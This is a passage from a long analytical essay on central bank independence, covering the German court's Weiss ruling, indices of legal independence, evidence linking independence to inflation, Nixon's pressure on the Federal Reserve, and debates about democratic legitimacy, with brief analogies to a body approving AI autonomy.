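In March 2015, with inflation close to zero, the European Central Bank began buying government bonds from investors. The national central banks did most of the buying, and by the end of 2019 the purchases had passed €2 trillion. A group of Germans, including the businessman Heinrich Weiss, complained to their country's constitutional court that this was no longer monetary policy. This mattered because the EU treaties give the bank power over monetary policy in the euro area but leave economic policy mainly to the member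 states.

The German judges referred the question to the Court of Justice, which upheld the programme in December 2018. National courts are supposed to accept such rulings. But on 5 May 2020 the German court ruled, by seven votes to one, that the European judgment was incomprehensible and did not bind it. This was the first time it had declared that EU institutions had exceeded their powers.

The dispute was about proportionality, the principle that a public body's measure must suit its aim, go no further than necessary, and not do harm out of proportion to its benefit. The German judges thought the European Central Bank had never shown that it had weighed the benefit of higher inflation against the side effects on savers, house prices, government debts and failing companies. Without such a test, they argued, the bank could pursue almost any economic policy by saying its purpose was price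 stability. They did not find that the purchases amounted to illegal lending to governments.

The court could not give orders to the European Central Bank, so it gave them to German institutions. It ruled that the Bundesbank would have to stop taking part after three months unless the European Central Bank showed, in a new decision, that the programme was proportionate. The threat was serious because the Bundesbank was the programme's largest buyer.

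Both sides then avoided a confrontation. The European Central Bank maintained that it answered only to the Court of Justice, but its Governing Council discussed the benefits and side effects of bond purchases at its June meeting and published a summary. It also let the Bundesbank pass unpublished documents to the German government and parliament. On 2 July the German parliament voted that the assessment was satisfactory, and the Bundesbank went on buying. The complainants asked the constitutional court to enforce its ruling, but the court refused in 2021. That June the European Commission started legal proceedings against Germany for defying the Court of Justice. It dropped them in December, after the German government formally accepted that EU law takes precedence and promised to do what it could to prevent a repeat.

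The ruling forced the bank to give a fuller justification, because the threatened sanction was large and had a deadline, but it did not force any bond sales. The public learned less than the German parliament did, since some of the documents stayed confidential.

The ruling also created two problems for independence. If every euro country's highest court could have set its own conditions in 2020, the European Central Bank would have had to satisfy 19 courts, whose demands might have differed. The proportionality test also requires unelected officials to decide how much harm to savers is acceptable for a given rise in inflation. That is a more political judgement than deciding how to reach 2% inflation, so a court that imposes the test to limit the bank's power may instead expand the bank's role.

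### Whether accountability weakens independence

Central bankers used to think that secrecy protected them. Montagu Norman, who ran the Bank of England between the world wars, is supposed to have lived by the motto "never apologize, never explain". Ferrara and colleagues write that until the late 1990s many people believed that deliberating in private limited political interference and let officials speak frankly. The economist Milton Friedman suspected a less noble motive, and thought that central bankers cared most about their prestige and avoiding accountability.

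Most central bankers now say that they need to explain themselves to stay independent. In *Central Bank Accountability, Independence, and Transparency*, a post for the International Monetary Fund, Adrian and Khan (2019) say that independence and accountability go together. They quote Lesetja Kganyago, South Africa's central bank governor, who argues that a bank under attack needs a public that understands its role and will defend it. Lord Bridges, who chaired the Lords inquiry, similarly told City A.M. in *Bank of England needs 'pruning' to deliver* that confidence in the Bank's independence comes from thorough accountability.

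Briault and colleagues, by contrast, scored the central banks of 14 industrialised countries in the 1990s and found that the more independent ones tended to be less accountable, as did those with a better record on inflation. Their explanation was that openness can partly replace independence. When the public doesn't know how much a government minds inflation, publishing the analysis behind each decision makes the government's priorities easier to see. That leaves less room for surprise inflation, and so less reason to attempt it. A bank the public already trusts has less need to publish its analysis. The index was simple and the sample small, and independent central banks have since become much more open. Even so, the study shows that independence did not depend on public explanations everywhere. The Bundesbank, for example, kept its independence for decades with few formal duties to explain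 itself.

Regular questioning can also bring back the pressure that delegation was meant to remove. In the 2024 debate, as Parallel Parliament records, one peer accepted the five-yearly review but opposed frequent parliamentary scrutiny because it could encourage the Bank to think in the short term again. The evidence that MEPs talk less about prices when unemployment is high in their home countries gives this worry some support, although a change of subject in a hearing puts much less pressure on a central bank than a threat of dismissal.

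A politician who can penalise a governor over next month's decision can push for a rate cut before an election. A review that looks back over several years and doesn't judge single decisions gives politicians much less opportunity to do this. Parliament could still respond to such a review by changing the Bank's mandate or the way its officials are chosen.

Such a review has to separate bad decisions from bad luck, which is difficult for anyone who knows less than the experts (overseers of a body approving AI autonomy would have the same trouble). The Bank of England missed its 2% inflation target badly in 2022, but it did about as well as other forecasters. To judge it fairly, a reviewer would need the Bank's own records to work out what a competent committee could have known in 2021.

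## What the evidence says about independence and inflation

Bad luck can explain a few years of high inflation under one central bank, but it should roughly even out across many countries and several decades. Economists have therefore compared inflation in countries with more and less independent central banks. They first needed a numerical measure of independence.

### How to score a central bank law

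Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) created the standard index of central bank independence in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*. They scored the central bank laws of 72 countries from 1950 to 1989 on 16 questions, each from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent). For example, a four-year term for the governor scores 0.25, and a term of more than eight years scores 1. They then combined the scores using weights they considered plausible. The table shows how the German and American scores for the 1980s are calculated.

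| Part of the law | Weight | Bundesbank | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| The governor's term, appointment, dismissal and other jobs | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Who makes policy and who wins a dispute | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Objectives | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Limits on direct loans to the government | 0.15 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Limits on lending through government securities | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
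| Who decides the terms of lending | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Who may borrow | 0.05 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Four smaller rules on lending | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| **Total** | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The Bundesbank's 0.69 in the first row is the average of four scores. It scored 1 for its president's long term, 0.75 for how he was chosen and 1 because the law had no provision for dismissing him. It scored 0 on the last question because the law did not bar him from holding another government post. Multiplying the average by the row's weight of 0.20 gives about 0.14. Weighting the other rows in the same way and adding them all up gives a total that also happens to be 0.69, the highest of any country in that decade.

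Some of these numbers measure a bank's goals rather than its freedom from politicians. The Federal Reserve lost points because Congress asked it to promote jobs as well as stable prices, which doesn't affect whether a president can interfere. Cukierman and colleagues included goals deliberately, to measure a bank's freedom to put price stability first. Studies that use the index therefore test independence and a narrow goal together.

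The scoring also involves guesswork. The Federal Reserve got 0.20 for disputes, the score for a country where the executive has the last word after due process, although no American law lets the president overrule a rate decision. Where a law had no clause on disputes, the authors scored it on their impression of the whole text. Because the index covers only the head of the bank, the Federal Reserve scored 0 for dismissal, even though the president can remove its governors only for cause.

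Later researchers have mostly extended the coverage. Garriga (2016) scored the laws of 182 countries for every year from 1970 to 2012 and recorded whether each reform raised or lowered independence, according to Poliscidata's *New Global Dataset Rewrites What Counts as Central Bank Independence*. Romelli (2024) uses 42 questions in six equally weighted groups but follows the 1992 scoring closely. He also gives a bank points for publishing audited accounts, on the theory that openness makes the bank harder for a government to capture.

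The International Monetary Fund's newer index, in *A New Measure of Central Bank Independence*, covers matters the 1992 index left out, such as who sits on the board and how the bank gets its money. Its weights come from a survey of 87 people, mostly central bank governors and their chief lawyers, who are well informed but not neutral.

These indices all score laws, which some countries ignore. Argentina's law scored 0.40 in the 1980s, well above Britain's 0.27, but by tradition the country's central bank governor offered to resign whenever the government, or even the finance minister, changed. The average Argentine governor lasted about 13 months between 1950 and 1989. Cukierman and colleagues therefore also counted how often each country replaced its governor.

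### Rich countries and poor countries

In the most famous comparison, published in 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers plotted average inflation from 1955 to 1988 against the legal independence of central banks in 16 rich countries. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and around 8% in Spain and New Zealand, whose banks were among the least independent. Dall'Orto Mas and colleagues describe the correlation as near-perfect. Alesina and Summers also found that independence had no large effect on growth or unemployment, so lower inflation did not seem to require slower growth or higher unemployment. But 16 countries is a small sample, and a plot of two variables can't show whether a third explains both.

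Cukierman and colleagues used a larger and more varied sample. For each country and decade, they calculated the average share of its value that money lost per year, which is 50% when inflation is 100%. This kept a few countries with extreme inflation from dominating the results. They then estimated how the loss varied with the legal score and the turnover of governors.

In industrial countries, a higher score for legal independence went with lower inflation. The estimate implies that moving from Norway's law, which scored 0.17, to Germany's would cut annual inflation by roughly three percentage points. In developing countries the law made no measurable difference, even though the typical law there scored as high as in industrial countries. Inflation there was instead linked to how often the central bank's governor changed. One extra change every five years went with inflation of, for example,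 18% instead of 11%.

In industrial countries, limits on lending to the government accounted for the link between independence and inflation. The scores for the governor's position, control of policy and the bank's objectives added nothing significant. Laws that are strict in one of these areas tend to be strict in others, so their separate effects are hard to measure. Still, the protections that get the most attention in public debate, such as long terms and rules on dismissal, have weaker statistical support than a ban on printing money for the government.

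In 1997, Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron examined why average inflation differed among 62 countries between 1973 and 1994. Openness to trade and the government's need for revenue helped to explain the differences, while legal independence hardly did. A government's finances may therefore matter more for inflation than its central bank law.

By 2010 studies had produced conflicting results, so Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan ran a meta-analysis, statistically combining the findings of 59 of them. They found that results in favour of independence were more likely to be published, which makes the average published estimate too large. After correcting for this publication bias, they still found that independence had an effect on inflation.

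Pohoață, Diaconașu and Negru (2023), in *The independence of Central Banks, a reductio ad impossibile*, cite the same meta-analysis when they argue that independence alone does not solve the problem of inflation. That is a fair point, but it is much weaker than their larger claim that independence is a chimera, since independence can help control inflation without being enough by itself.

More recent data have also changed the findings for poorer countries. In 2020 Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez studied 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that those with more independent central banks in law had lower inflation, especially if they were more democratic. Cukierman and colleagues had much less evidence because their data ended in 1989, before many of these countries reformed their laws.

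### Posen's objection

Adam Posen, an economist who later joined the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, argued in the 1990s that political opposition to inflation explains the low inflation credited to central bank independence. In his account, some countries have powerful groups that dislike inflation, above all in the financial sector. These groups press for an independent central bank and then defend it when it raises interest rates. By this argument, a country without such groups could copy the Bundesbank's law and still not get Germany's low inflation.

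Japan's record supports his argument. In the 1980s the country had one of the least independent central banks in the rich world and inflation of only 3%, which Cukierman and colleagues attribute to a finance ministry that was unusually hostile to inflation. Germany is a more mixed case, because its central bank's independence came only partly from German voters. Memories of the hyperinflation of the early 1920s helped to produce the independent Bundesbank, but so did the Allies' wish for a decentralised banking system after the war, as Dall'Orto Mas and colleagues note.

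Causation can also run from inflation to turnover, because governments fire central bank governors when inflation is high. Cukierman and colleagues found that high inflation in one decade predicted more dismissals and resignations in the next, and that high turnover in turn predicted more inflation, a pattern they call a vicious circle. When they used information from the previous decade to correct for inflation's effect on turnover, turnover still seemed to raise inflation. But this correction does not remove the influence of a national dislike of inflation, which can last for generations.

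A better method is to compare a country before and after a reform, since its older habits and attitudes are the same in both periods. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, Pablo Querubín and James Robinson did this in 2008, grouping countries by how tightly their political institutions constrained the people in power. Reform reduced inflation in countries with moderate constraints. Rulers under very weak constraints could ignore the new law, while strong constraints already prevented most of the abuse it was meant to stop.

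This finding fits poorly with the famous comparison of 16 rich countries, most of which had strong institutions throughout. Acemoglu and his co-authors also found signs of a "seesaw effect", in which a government that can no longer use the central bank to reward its supporters spends more on them instead.

Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead, because a country may reform its central bank just when voters lose patience with inflation, and inflation might have fallen without the reform. In 2021 Philipp Baumann, Michael Schomaker and Enzo Rossi tried to correct for this by mapping which economic variables influence which and using machine learning to adjust for them. They found no strong support for the claim that years of independence necessarily lower inflation. But their data covered 1998 to 2010, when inflation was low in most countries and even a central bank that followed politicians'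 wishes had less chance to do harm.

The British reform of May 1997 is a cleaner test of one part of the argument, because investors had not expected the new government to give the Bank of England control of interest rates so soon. After the announcement, the gap between the yields on ordinary and inflation-protected British bonds, a rough measure of expected inflation, narrowed by around half a percentage point. Posen's argument does not explain this, because British attitudes to inflation can't have changed in a few days. But the change is evidence only about what investors believed, and part of their reaction may have been relief that the new chancellor was serious about inflation at all.

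### Nixon's pressure on the Federal Reserve

Another approach is to measure political pressure directly. Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, went through the daily schedules of American presidents from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings, calls and meals with Federal Reserve officials. Bill Clinton had 6 contacts in eight years, and Richard Nixon had 160 in less than six years.

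A president in a recession may just want advice, so a contact is not necessarily pressure. Drechsel therefore built his study around an episode where the motive seems clear. Nixon believed that a weak economy and tight money had hurt him in the 1960 election, which he lost. When he swore in Arthur Burns as chair in 1970, he joked that he hoped Burns would independently "conclude that my views are the ones that should be followed". In the second half of 1971, with an election a year away, Nixon had 34 contacts with Burns.

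Burns complained in his diary about a stern letter in which Nixon demanded faster growth in the money supply. The diary does not prove that he gave in, but the dissents on the committee suggest it. Between his appointment and the 1972 election, 20 of the 22 dissenting votes were for tighter policy. Between the election and Nixon's resignation, 12 of 17 were for easier policy.

Drechsel used a statistical model to predict the number of contacts, interest rates, prices, output and government finances in each quarter from the previous two years of data. He then searched the prediction errors for a kind of surprise that raised the number of contacts, lowered interest rates and raised prices, and that accounted for most of the jump in contacts in late 1971. Finally, he traced what happened to the economy after such surprises.

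Ten extra contacts in one quarter reduced interest rates by about one percentage point and left prices about 4% higher after several years. Drechsel scales this effect to half of Nixon's 34 contacts and concludes that this much pressure, for six months, raises prices by about 7% over the following decade. Scaling to all 34 contacts gives about 14%. American prices doubled between 1971 and 1981, so most of that inflation had other causes.

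The pressure also brought no measurable growth. An ordinary interest rate cut of the same size raised output by about 2% after two years and had only a brief effect on prices. Drechsel thinks the effects differed because people read in the newspapers that the president was pressuring the central bank, and came to expect more inflation. When he looked specifically at pressure that led to more press coverage, the same cut in interest rates raised prices by over 8% instead of 4%.

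This complicates the argument that independence works by making interference visible. Publicity may take away the politician's reward, as the inflation-bias model implies, but it did not stop the interference and seems to have made inflation worse. The explanation is also incomplete. Expected inflation began to rise only about three years after the pressure, so it is unclear why output did not rise in the meantime.

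The estimates are uncertain. Drechsel's method assumes that prices rise in the first two quarters, so only the later increase is a finding. His main results rely on ranges that contain the true value with 68% probability, a looser standard than the usual 90% or 95%. The effect is also weaker when he leaves out the years before 1951. In an earlier version of the paper, *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), the 7% figure was more than 8%.

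Adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Federal Reserve in the 1960s gives similar results, so the findings don't rest on Nixon alone. However, they depend on the claim that Burns eased policy because Nixon wanted him to. The economist Robert Hetzel accepts that Nixon applied pressure but thinks Burns had his own reasons for easing, since Burns blamed inflation on causes such as union power rather than on monetary policy.

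### How markets react to presidential attacks

Counting meetings would miss most of Donald Trump's pressure on the Federal Reserve. Drechsel found only nine contacts with Trump in the Fed chairs' calendars during his first term, but Trump also criticised the central bank publicly on Twitter. In a 2023 study, Francesco Bianchi and three co-authors looked at futures contracts whose value depends on the policy rate in later months, and compared their prices just before and just after each tweet. The window was so short that other news was unlikely to explain a change.

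On average, the tweets lowered the interest rate traders expected. An early version of the study put the combined effect at about 0.1 percentage points, less than half of an ordinary rate cut. Share prices rose and long-term bond yields fell. Traders evidently thought the Federal Reserve would give in a little, even though Trump had not removed anyone.

Threats of dismissal can raise long-term rates. On 21 April 2025, while Trump was attacking Jerome Powell and his advisers were studying whether he could fire him, American shares fell by more than 2%, the dollar dropped to a three-year low and long-term bond yields rose. Trump said the next day that he had no intention of firing Powell, and shares recovered. News about tariffs was also moving markets that month, so it is hard to say how much of these moves was due to concern about the Federal Reserve.

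Higher long-term yields would make sense, however, if lenders feared that a less independent central bank would let inflation rise. Most American mortgages have rates fixed for decades, and those rates follow long-term yields more closely than the policy rate. A president who threatens the Federal Reserve to get cheaper mortgages could therefore make them more expensive.

### Delegation outside monetary policy

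These studies test whether independent central banks produce less inflation, which is what those banks most wanted to reduce. They don't test whether experts generally make better decisions than politicians. Every country measures inflation in much the same way, so researchers can compare Norway with Argentina. They have no common measure of financial stability, which makes independent financial regulators much harder to compare.

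Paul Tucker, the former deputy governor, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. According to Dall'Orto Mas and colleagues, he thinks the case for independence covers monetary policy but not a central bank's regulation of finance. Stable prices protect people from a state that could otherwise tax them through surprise inflation, and he sees no equivalent argument for bank supervision.

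Evidence from electricity regulation suggests that delegation can help with broken promises outside monetary policy. Investors in power stations also face time inconsistency, because a government can force prices down once a station is built. A 2006 study by John Cubbin and Jon Stern covered 28 developing countries from 1980 to 2001. Countries with a proper electricity law and a regulator outside the ministry built more generating capacity per person. This doesn't show that delegation helps with other difficulties, such as deciding how much risk the public should accept.

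The central bank studies are more useful for showing what could go wrong with an approving body for AI autonomy. The body's legal protections might mean little if ministers replaced its members every year. If the law stopped ministers from pushing autonomy steps through the body, the seesaw effect suggests they might look for another route, such as relabelling a step as routine maintenance. A legislature could make both problems easier to spot by requiring the body to publish how long its members stay and every contact they have with ministers and AI companies. Drechsel had to reconstruct the American record of such contacts from presidential archives, decades after most of them took place.

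## Is the arrangement democratic?

Low inflation does not settle whether unelected officials should control interest rates, since a competent dictator might also keep prices stable. Nobody voted for the nine members of the Monetary Policy Committee, yet in November 2026 they made borrowing more expensive for millions of households. Their defenders answer that Parliament chose the committee's goal and can take its power back.

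### Voters who tie their own hands

In *How Democratic Is The Euro?* (2018), the economist Dani Rodrik makes the case for what he calls democratic delegation. Voters who expect any government to give in to the temptation of surprise inflation may get more of what they want if someone else sets interest rates. This is similar to giving a friend your car keys before a party, which gives up some control for the evening so that you get home safely.

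The comparison is imperfect because partygoers bind only themselves. The Parliament of 1998 also bound people who were too young to vote, and the defence works for them only if they can undo the arrangement. In Britain, an ordinary majority in Parliament can do that. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone makes the same point about the Bundesbank in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (1998). The bank's independence rested on an ordinary law, and he thinks this is why even it had to follow a policy that elected politicians could broadly accept in the long run. In 1990, Chancellor Helmut Kohl imposed immediate monetary union with East Germany despite the bank president's loud objections.

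But a promise is less credible if politicians can easily withdraw it. Majone therefore wants overruling an agency to be neither too easy nor too hard, and he gives German merger law as an example. If the Federal Cartel Office blocks a merger, the companies can ask the economics minister to allow it for the sake of the wider economy. The minister must weigh those benefits against the Cartel Office's findings and get the opinion of another independent body, which makes any interference visible to the public. Ministers have rarely overruled the office.

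The European Central Bank does worse by this standard. It began with democratic consent, because national parliaments ratified the treaty that created it. But changing the treaty requires every member state to agree, so Italian voters can't withdraw that consent by electing a new government, or even by persuading most of Europe.

Rodrik also objects to the European Central Bank's freedom to choose its own inflation target. Suppose Italy is in a slump and its goods must become 2% cheaper than German ones before it can recover. If German prices are rising by 2% a year, Italian prices only have to stay flat for a year. If German prices are flat, Italian prices must fall by 2%, which usually means wage cuts and unemployment. A lower target therefore puts more of the burden on countries already in trouble. Rodrik finds it hard to justify leaving that choice to unelected officials.

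### Majone's line between efficiency and redistribution

Majone distinguishes two kinds of policy problem. Efficiency problems have solutions that leave people better off without making anyone worse off. In redistributive problems, one group gains what another loses. In a reply to the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, he argues that deliberation helps people find efficient solutions, but that debate and wide participation can do harm when the issue is redistributive. His example is the EU's long-running argument over farm subsidies. Experts can look for an efficient solution, and the public can judge the experts by their results. But no expert can prove how much a farmer deserves at a taxpayer's expense, so elected politicians have to decide that.

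The inflation bias is a problem of efficiency, because a central bank that removes it takes nothing from anyone. Majone points out that taxation is technical too, yet elected politicians write tax laws in great detail. The main difference is that tax laws openly determine who pays.

Real decisions are rarely only about efficiency or only about redistribution. An environmental rule may be efficient overall and still force a factory to close, and Majone accepts that only elected politicians should resolve the conflict when such side effects are large. He also warns that legislators can delegate their powers to an agency but not their legitimacy, so the agency has to earn its own by giving reasons, following open procedures and getting results.

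### Tucker's conditions for delegation

Paul Tucker, who left the Bank of England in 2013, thinks unelected officials hold too much power. In *Unelected Power* (2018), he is especially concerned about the aftermath of a disaster. Voters angry with a government can vote it out and keep their faith in the system, but they cannot vote out a central banker, so a serious mistake may turn them against the system. Tucker adds in *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that courts cannot solve this, because a judge can check that an agency obeyed the law but cannot supply voters' consent.

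He proposes seven conditions, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints from his book. He argues that a legislature should create an independent agency only after wide public debate, and only if all seven hold. The conditions are general enough to cover agencies outside finance, including one that approves AI autonomy.

| Condition | A case that fails or raises doubts |
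|---|---|
| The legislature can specify the goal | The American communications regulator, which must serve the "public convenience, interest, or necessity" |
| Public preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost | Environmental policy, which Tucker contrasts with financial stability |
| Politicians would find it hard to commit to a settled policy | A task that needs expertise and nothing else |
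| The tools should work, and experts outside the agency can judge them | New tools with effects that nobody can yet predict |
| The agency will not make big choices about distribution, values or political power | Tax and social security |
| The legislature can oversee both the agency and the law behind it | Bank supervision carried out in secret |
| Society can reward success with esteem | A country where officials gain no respect for doing the job well |

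The argument depends mostly on the commitment problem. If expertise were enough, an independent panel could publish its advice and leave the decision to a minister. Britain did roughly this just before 1997, when the governor advised the chancellor at monthly meetings and the minutes were later published. In May 1995 the chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, rejected the governor's advice to raise rates. Expected inflation fell when the Bank of England took over the decision two years later, which suggests that investors saw a difference between the Bank advising on rates and setting them.

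A specific goal limits politicians as well as officials. The American securities regulator must protect investors, keep markets fair and help companies raise capital, in no stated order. A president can therefore change its policy just by appointing a chair who cares most about one of the three. If the law ranked the goals, appointing a new chair would change policy much less.

Secrecy makes bank supervision hard to defend. Supervisors say they cannot publish what they know about a bank's condition because doing so might cause a panic. Legislators therefore learn of a mistake only after the bank has failed. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime.

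Central bankers have no election to win and no profits to make, so they need some other reason to stick to an unpopular policy. Tucker thinks a good reputation can provide it.

Tucker adds many rules for designing an agency, such as long terms, equal votes and no ruinous fines. Jens van 't Klooster, a political philosopher, counts between 17 and more than 40 conditions in his review of *Unelected Power* (2019), depending on how one treats the sub-clauses. He thinks it implausible that every one is necessary. It would be odd to call an agency illegitimate only because its officials lack prestige. He suggests treating the full list as sufficient to justify an agency but not always necessary. This reading is more sensible but makes the list less useful, because most real agencies meet only some of the conditions. Money and Banking, for instance, finds that the Federal Reserve falls short in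 several ways but still considers its independence justified.

### Who bears the risk of a mistake

Joseph Stiglitz argued in *Central Banking in a Democratic Society* (1998) that setting interest rates requires value judgements. Nobody knows exactly how low unemployment can go before inflation rises. Raising rates early protects savers from inflation, but some workers may lose their jobs unnecessarily. If the committee waits, it protects those workers but puts savers at risk. Economists can estimate the odds of each mistake, but they can't determine from their training who should bear the risk. Stiglitz wanted the people affected, including workers, to have a voice in the decision.

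Defenders reply that interest rates go up and down, so a family with a mortgage loses in some years and gains in others. Parliament can also compensate the losers through taxes and benefits. As van 't Klooster explains, Tucker's condition allows such side effects if the mandate settles the important trade-offs in advance.

Van 't Klooster doubts that any mandate can do this. There is no clear formula for how much unemployment to accept, and a legislature that kept revising its instructions would be taking the decision back. The point about ups and downs also doesn't help someone who loses a job at 58 and never finds another. Stiglitz is right that the committee makes value choices, but how large they are depends on the mandate, and most legislatures have said less than they could about how quickly inflation should return to target.

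### Decisions that nobody foresaw

Majone recalls that in 2005 he thought the European Central Bank's problems of legitimacy were "circumscribed and manageable". Three years later, central banks had to fight a financial crisis with powers that few legislators had thought about. Van 't Klooster describes emergency loans that determined which banks would survive. The Federal Reserve also lent dollars to foreign central banks so they could lend to their own banks. This made it the lender of last resort for much of the world, although most of the people who depended on it had no vote in the United States.

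The European Central Bank went furthest into ordinary politics. In August 2011 its president and his designated successor wrote to the Italian prime minister asking for changes to wage bargaining and the rules on dismissing workers. A few days later, the bank began buying Italian government bonds. Van 't Klooster regards such requests as conditions for the bank's support. Few subjects divide voters more than labour law, and the treaties gave the bank no power over it.

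Tucker proposes deciding beforehand what happens when an agency reaches the limits of its powers. If it needs a new power, only elected politicians should grant it, openly and for a limited time. If it already has the power but would be using it in a way nobody imagined, it should consult them first. He thinks the European Central Bank should have consulted them.

Britain came closer to this in 2009, when the chancellor authorised the Bank of England's bond purchases in an exchange of published letters and the Treasury promised to cover any losses. The purchases lost money when interest rates rose after 2021, and the Treasury has since paid the Bank tens of billions of pounds. Taxpayers carried a large risk, so it was appropriate that an elected minister had agreed to it.

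Consultation has its own dangers. A government struggling to borrow will want its central bank to buy its bonds, and a private conversation can easily become an instruction. Tucker would therefore let independence be suspended, even in a disaster, only by a formal and public legal measure. It is also unclear whom the central bank should consult in the euro area, which has no single government.

Repeated emergencies weaken another argument for independence. According to *The crisis of long-termism*, European institutions justified their power by saying they could look further ahead than elected governments. That claim is harder to believe when the institutions are improvising from one crisis to the next.

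### Bond purchases and wealth

Quantitative easing (QE) affects wealth more directly than an ordinary rate change. When a central bank buys bonds, it pushes up their price. The sellers put much of the money into shares and other assets, which raises those prices too, and the gains go to people who already own the assets. Van 't Klooster cites Bank of England estimates that its purchases made the poorest tenth of British households about £3,000 wealthier on average, and the wealthiest tenth about £350,000.

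Peter Dietsch, François Claveau and Clément Fontan made central banks' effect on inequality one of their main complaints in *Do Central Banks Serve the People?* (2018). The title refers to the mission statement that Mark Carney introduced in 2014 as governor of the Bank of England, which committed the Bank to the good of the people. In an earlier study, the three analysed central bankers' speeches and found that the bankers disclaimed responsibility for this effect.

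The £350,000 figure is less damning than it looks. The Bank's researchers included ordinary rate cuts in their estimates, and they found that households gained by fairly similar proportions, so the usual measures of inequality hardly changed. A 10% gain is £3,000 for a household with £30,000 and £350,000 for one with £3.5 million. Without the stimulus, more people would also have lost their jobs, and poorer households have the least savings to fall back on.

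But a proportional gain is not neutral for everyone. If house prices and savings both rise by 10%, a renter with £20,000 saved gains £2,000, while a £200,000 house costs £20,000 more. Tucker accepts that the purchases affect distribution but argues that elected governments are ultimately responsible, since they can tax the winners. He is right that governments have the authority, but the gains arrive at once and new taxes may never come, so a central bank can't assume that governments will correct the result.

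Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, raised a broader doubt in a 2017 exchange with Tucker. He argued that when inflation is too low, there is no temptation to create too much of it, so the main reason for independence no longer applies. Central banks had meanwhile moved closer to political matters, such as managing the government's debt and deciding who gets credit.

Tucker gave two replies. First, politicians would have found it hard to provide the stimulus themselves after 2008, because low rates annoy savers, who vote. Lenders would also have feared that a government with large debts would let inflation destroy the value of those debts. His second reply is constitutional. Surprise inflation works like a tax, and in a democracy the legislature approves taxes. If ministers controlled money creation, they could impose that tax without the legislature's approval.

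That reply is persuasive about who should decide how much money to create, but it does not justify giving a central bank free choice over what it buys. Tucker would keep purchases as small as the goal allows. If a central bank must buy private bonds, he wants it to buy from as many industries as possible and to select the bonds by a formula, so that officials do not favour particular companies. In the *Weiss* case, the German judges instead asked the European Central Bank itself to weigh the harm to savers and others against the benefits.

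### Climate policy

The European Central Bank's purchases of company bonds show that a formula can favour some industries too. The bank started buying them in 2016, broadly in proportion to the value of each company's eligible bonds, and called this market neutrality. But oil companies, power companies and carmakers issue many bonds, while many small or service companies issue none. If heavy polluters produced 10% of a country's output but issued 30% of its eligible bonds, they would get about 30% of the purchases. Research that van 't Klooster cites found that the actual purchases strongly favoured carbon-intensive industries such as fossil fuel extraction.

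Central banks have responded to this kind of problem in three ways. The European Central Bank changed its policy on its own initiative, and from October 2022 it favoured companies with lower emissions and better climate plans. In Britain, the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, rewrote the Bank of England's remit in March 2021 to include the transition to a net zero economy, and the Bank then changed how it chose company bonds. In January 2023 Jerome Powell said that the Federal Reserve would not become a climate policymaker, and that using its tools for climate goals would be inappropriate unless Congress passed a law telling it to.

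Supporters of the European approach can point to the bank's secondary duty to support the EU's general economic policies. Elected governments and the European Parliament have also written a net zero target into EU law. But the EU has many other aims. A bank allowed to favour clean companies to protect the environment could also favour companies in poor regions to reduce unemployment, and the treaty doesn't rank these aims. Officials who pick one of them are setting priorities that voters disagree about.

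Keeping the old formula would also have been a choice, since it favoured polluters and nobody had voted for that either. Van 't Klooster goes further and asks whether governments can deal with climate change or provide decent housing unless money creation serves those purposes too. He accepts that central banks would then have to coordinate with governments and answer to them in new ways, but he leaves open how.

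The British sequence deals best with the democratic objection, because an elected minister decided that climate should count and experts then worked out how to apply this to a bond portfolio. But the next chancellor can remove the instruction, so companies will hesitate to rely on it when they invest. A government that wants a lasting climate policy would do better with taxes, subsidies or regulation, which a legislature can vote on directly.

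### A shared outlook

Independence may also give power to one profession and its allies. Palley calls the debate "rigged" because central banks that discuss their own independence invite insiders and economists who already support it. In August 2019 all four living former chairs of the Federal Reserve published a joint defence of independence in the *Wall Street Journal*. Palley also complains that critics get labelled as populists instead of answered.

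Even defenders accept part of this. José Manuel González-Páramo (2024), in *In Defense of Central Bank Independence against its Enthusiasts*, lists demands from the financial sector and from central bankers among the reasons independence spread. He also cites a survey in which 62% of central bank governors, but only 13% of academic economists, saw no future threat to central bank independence. González-Páramo, who used to sit on the European Central Bank's board, warns his former colleagues against complacency.

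Tucker doubts that independence is simply a gift from conservative politicians to bankers who hate inflation. In Britain, a Labour government granted it. He suggests that left-wing parties have more to gain, because lenders trust them less on inflation and charge them more to borrow. Right-wing parties may prefer to leave interest rates under politicians' control, in the hope that a left-wing government will mismanage them and lose the next election.

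This helps explain who created independent central banks, but not whose views prevail inside them. Tucker's condition about esteem could make the problem worse, depending on whose esteem officials want. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, bureaucrats try to impress their profession and future employers, and for central bankers those employers are often investment firms. Ben Bernanke became an adviser to the hedge fund Citadel in 2015, the year after he left the Federal Reserve. Such prospects could matter even if he did nothing improper. Officials who spend their careers among investors may come to see the economy as investors do.

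Tucker's safeguards are a committee whose members vote as equals, appointments that need the approval of more than one politician, and outside experts who can criticise the results. These safeguards work poorly if the critics all learned the same economics. In 2021 most outside forecasters made the same mistake about inflation as the Bank of England, so their agreement with the Bank gave little protection.

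### Legislatures out of practice

Leah Downey, a political theorist, makes the most basic objection in *Our Money* (2024). According to New Books Network's *Leah Downey, "Our Money"*, she defends the legislature's power to decide who can create money and on what terms. In her account, according to Geoff Crocker's review of *Our Money* (2025), the power to create money belongs to the state. Voters entrust it to a government, which delegates it to a central bank. Private banks exercise much of it, because a bank that lends £10,000 adds £10,000 to the borrower's account, and that deposit is new money.

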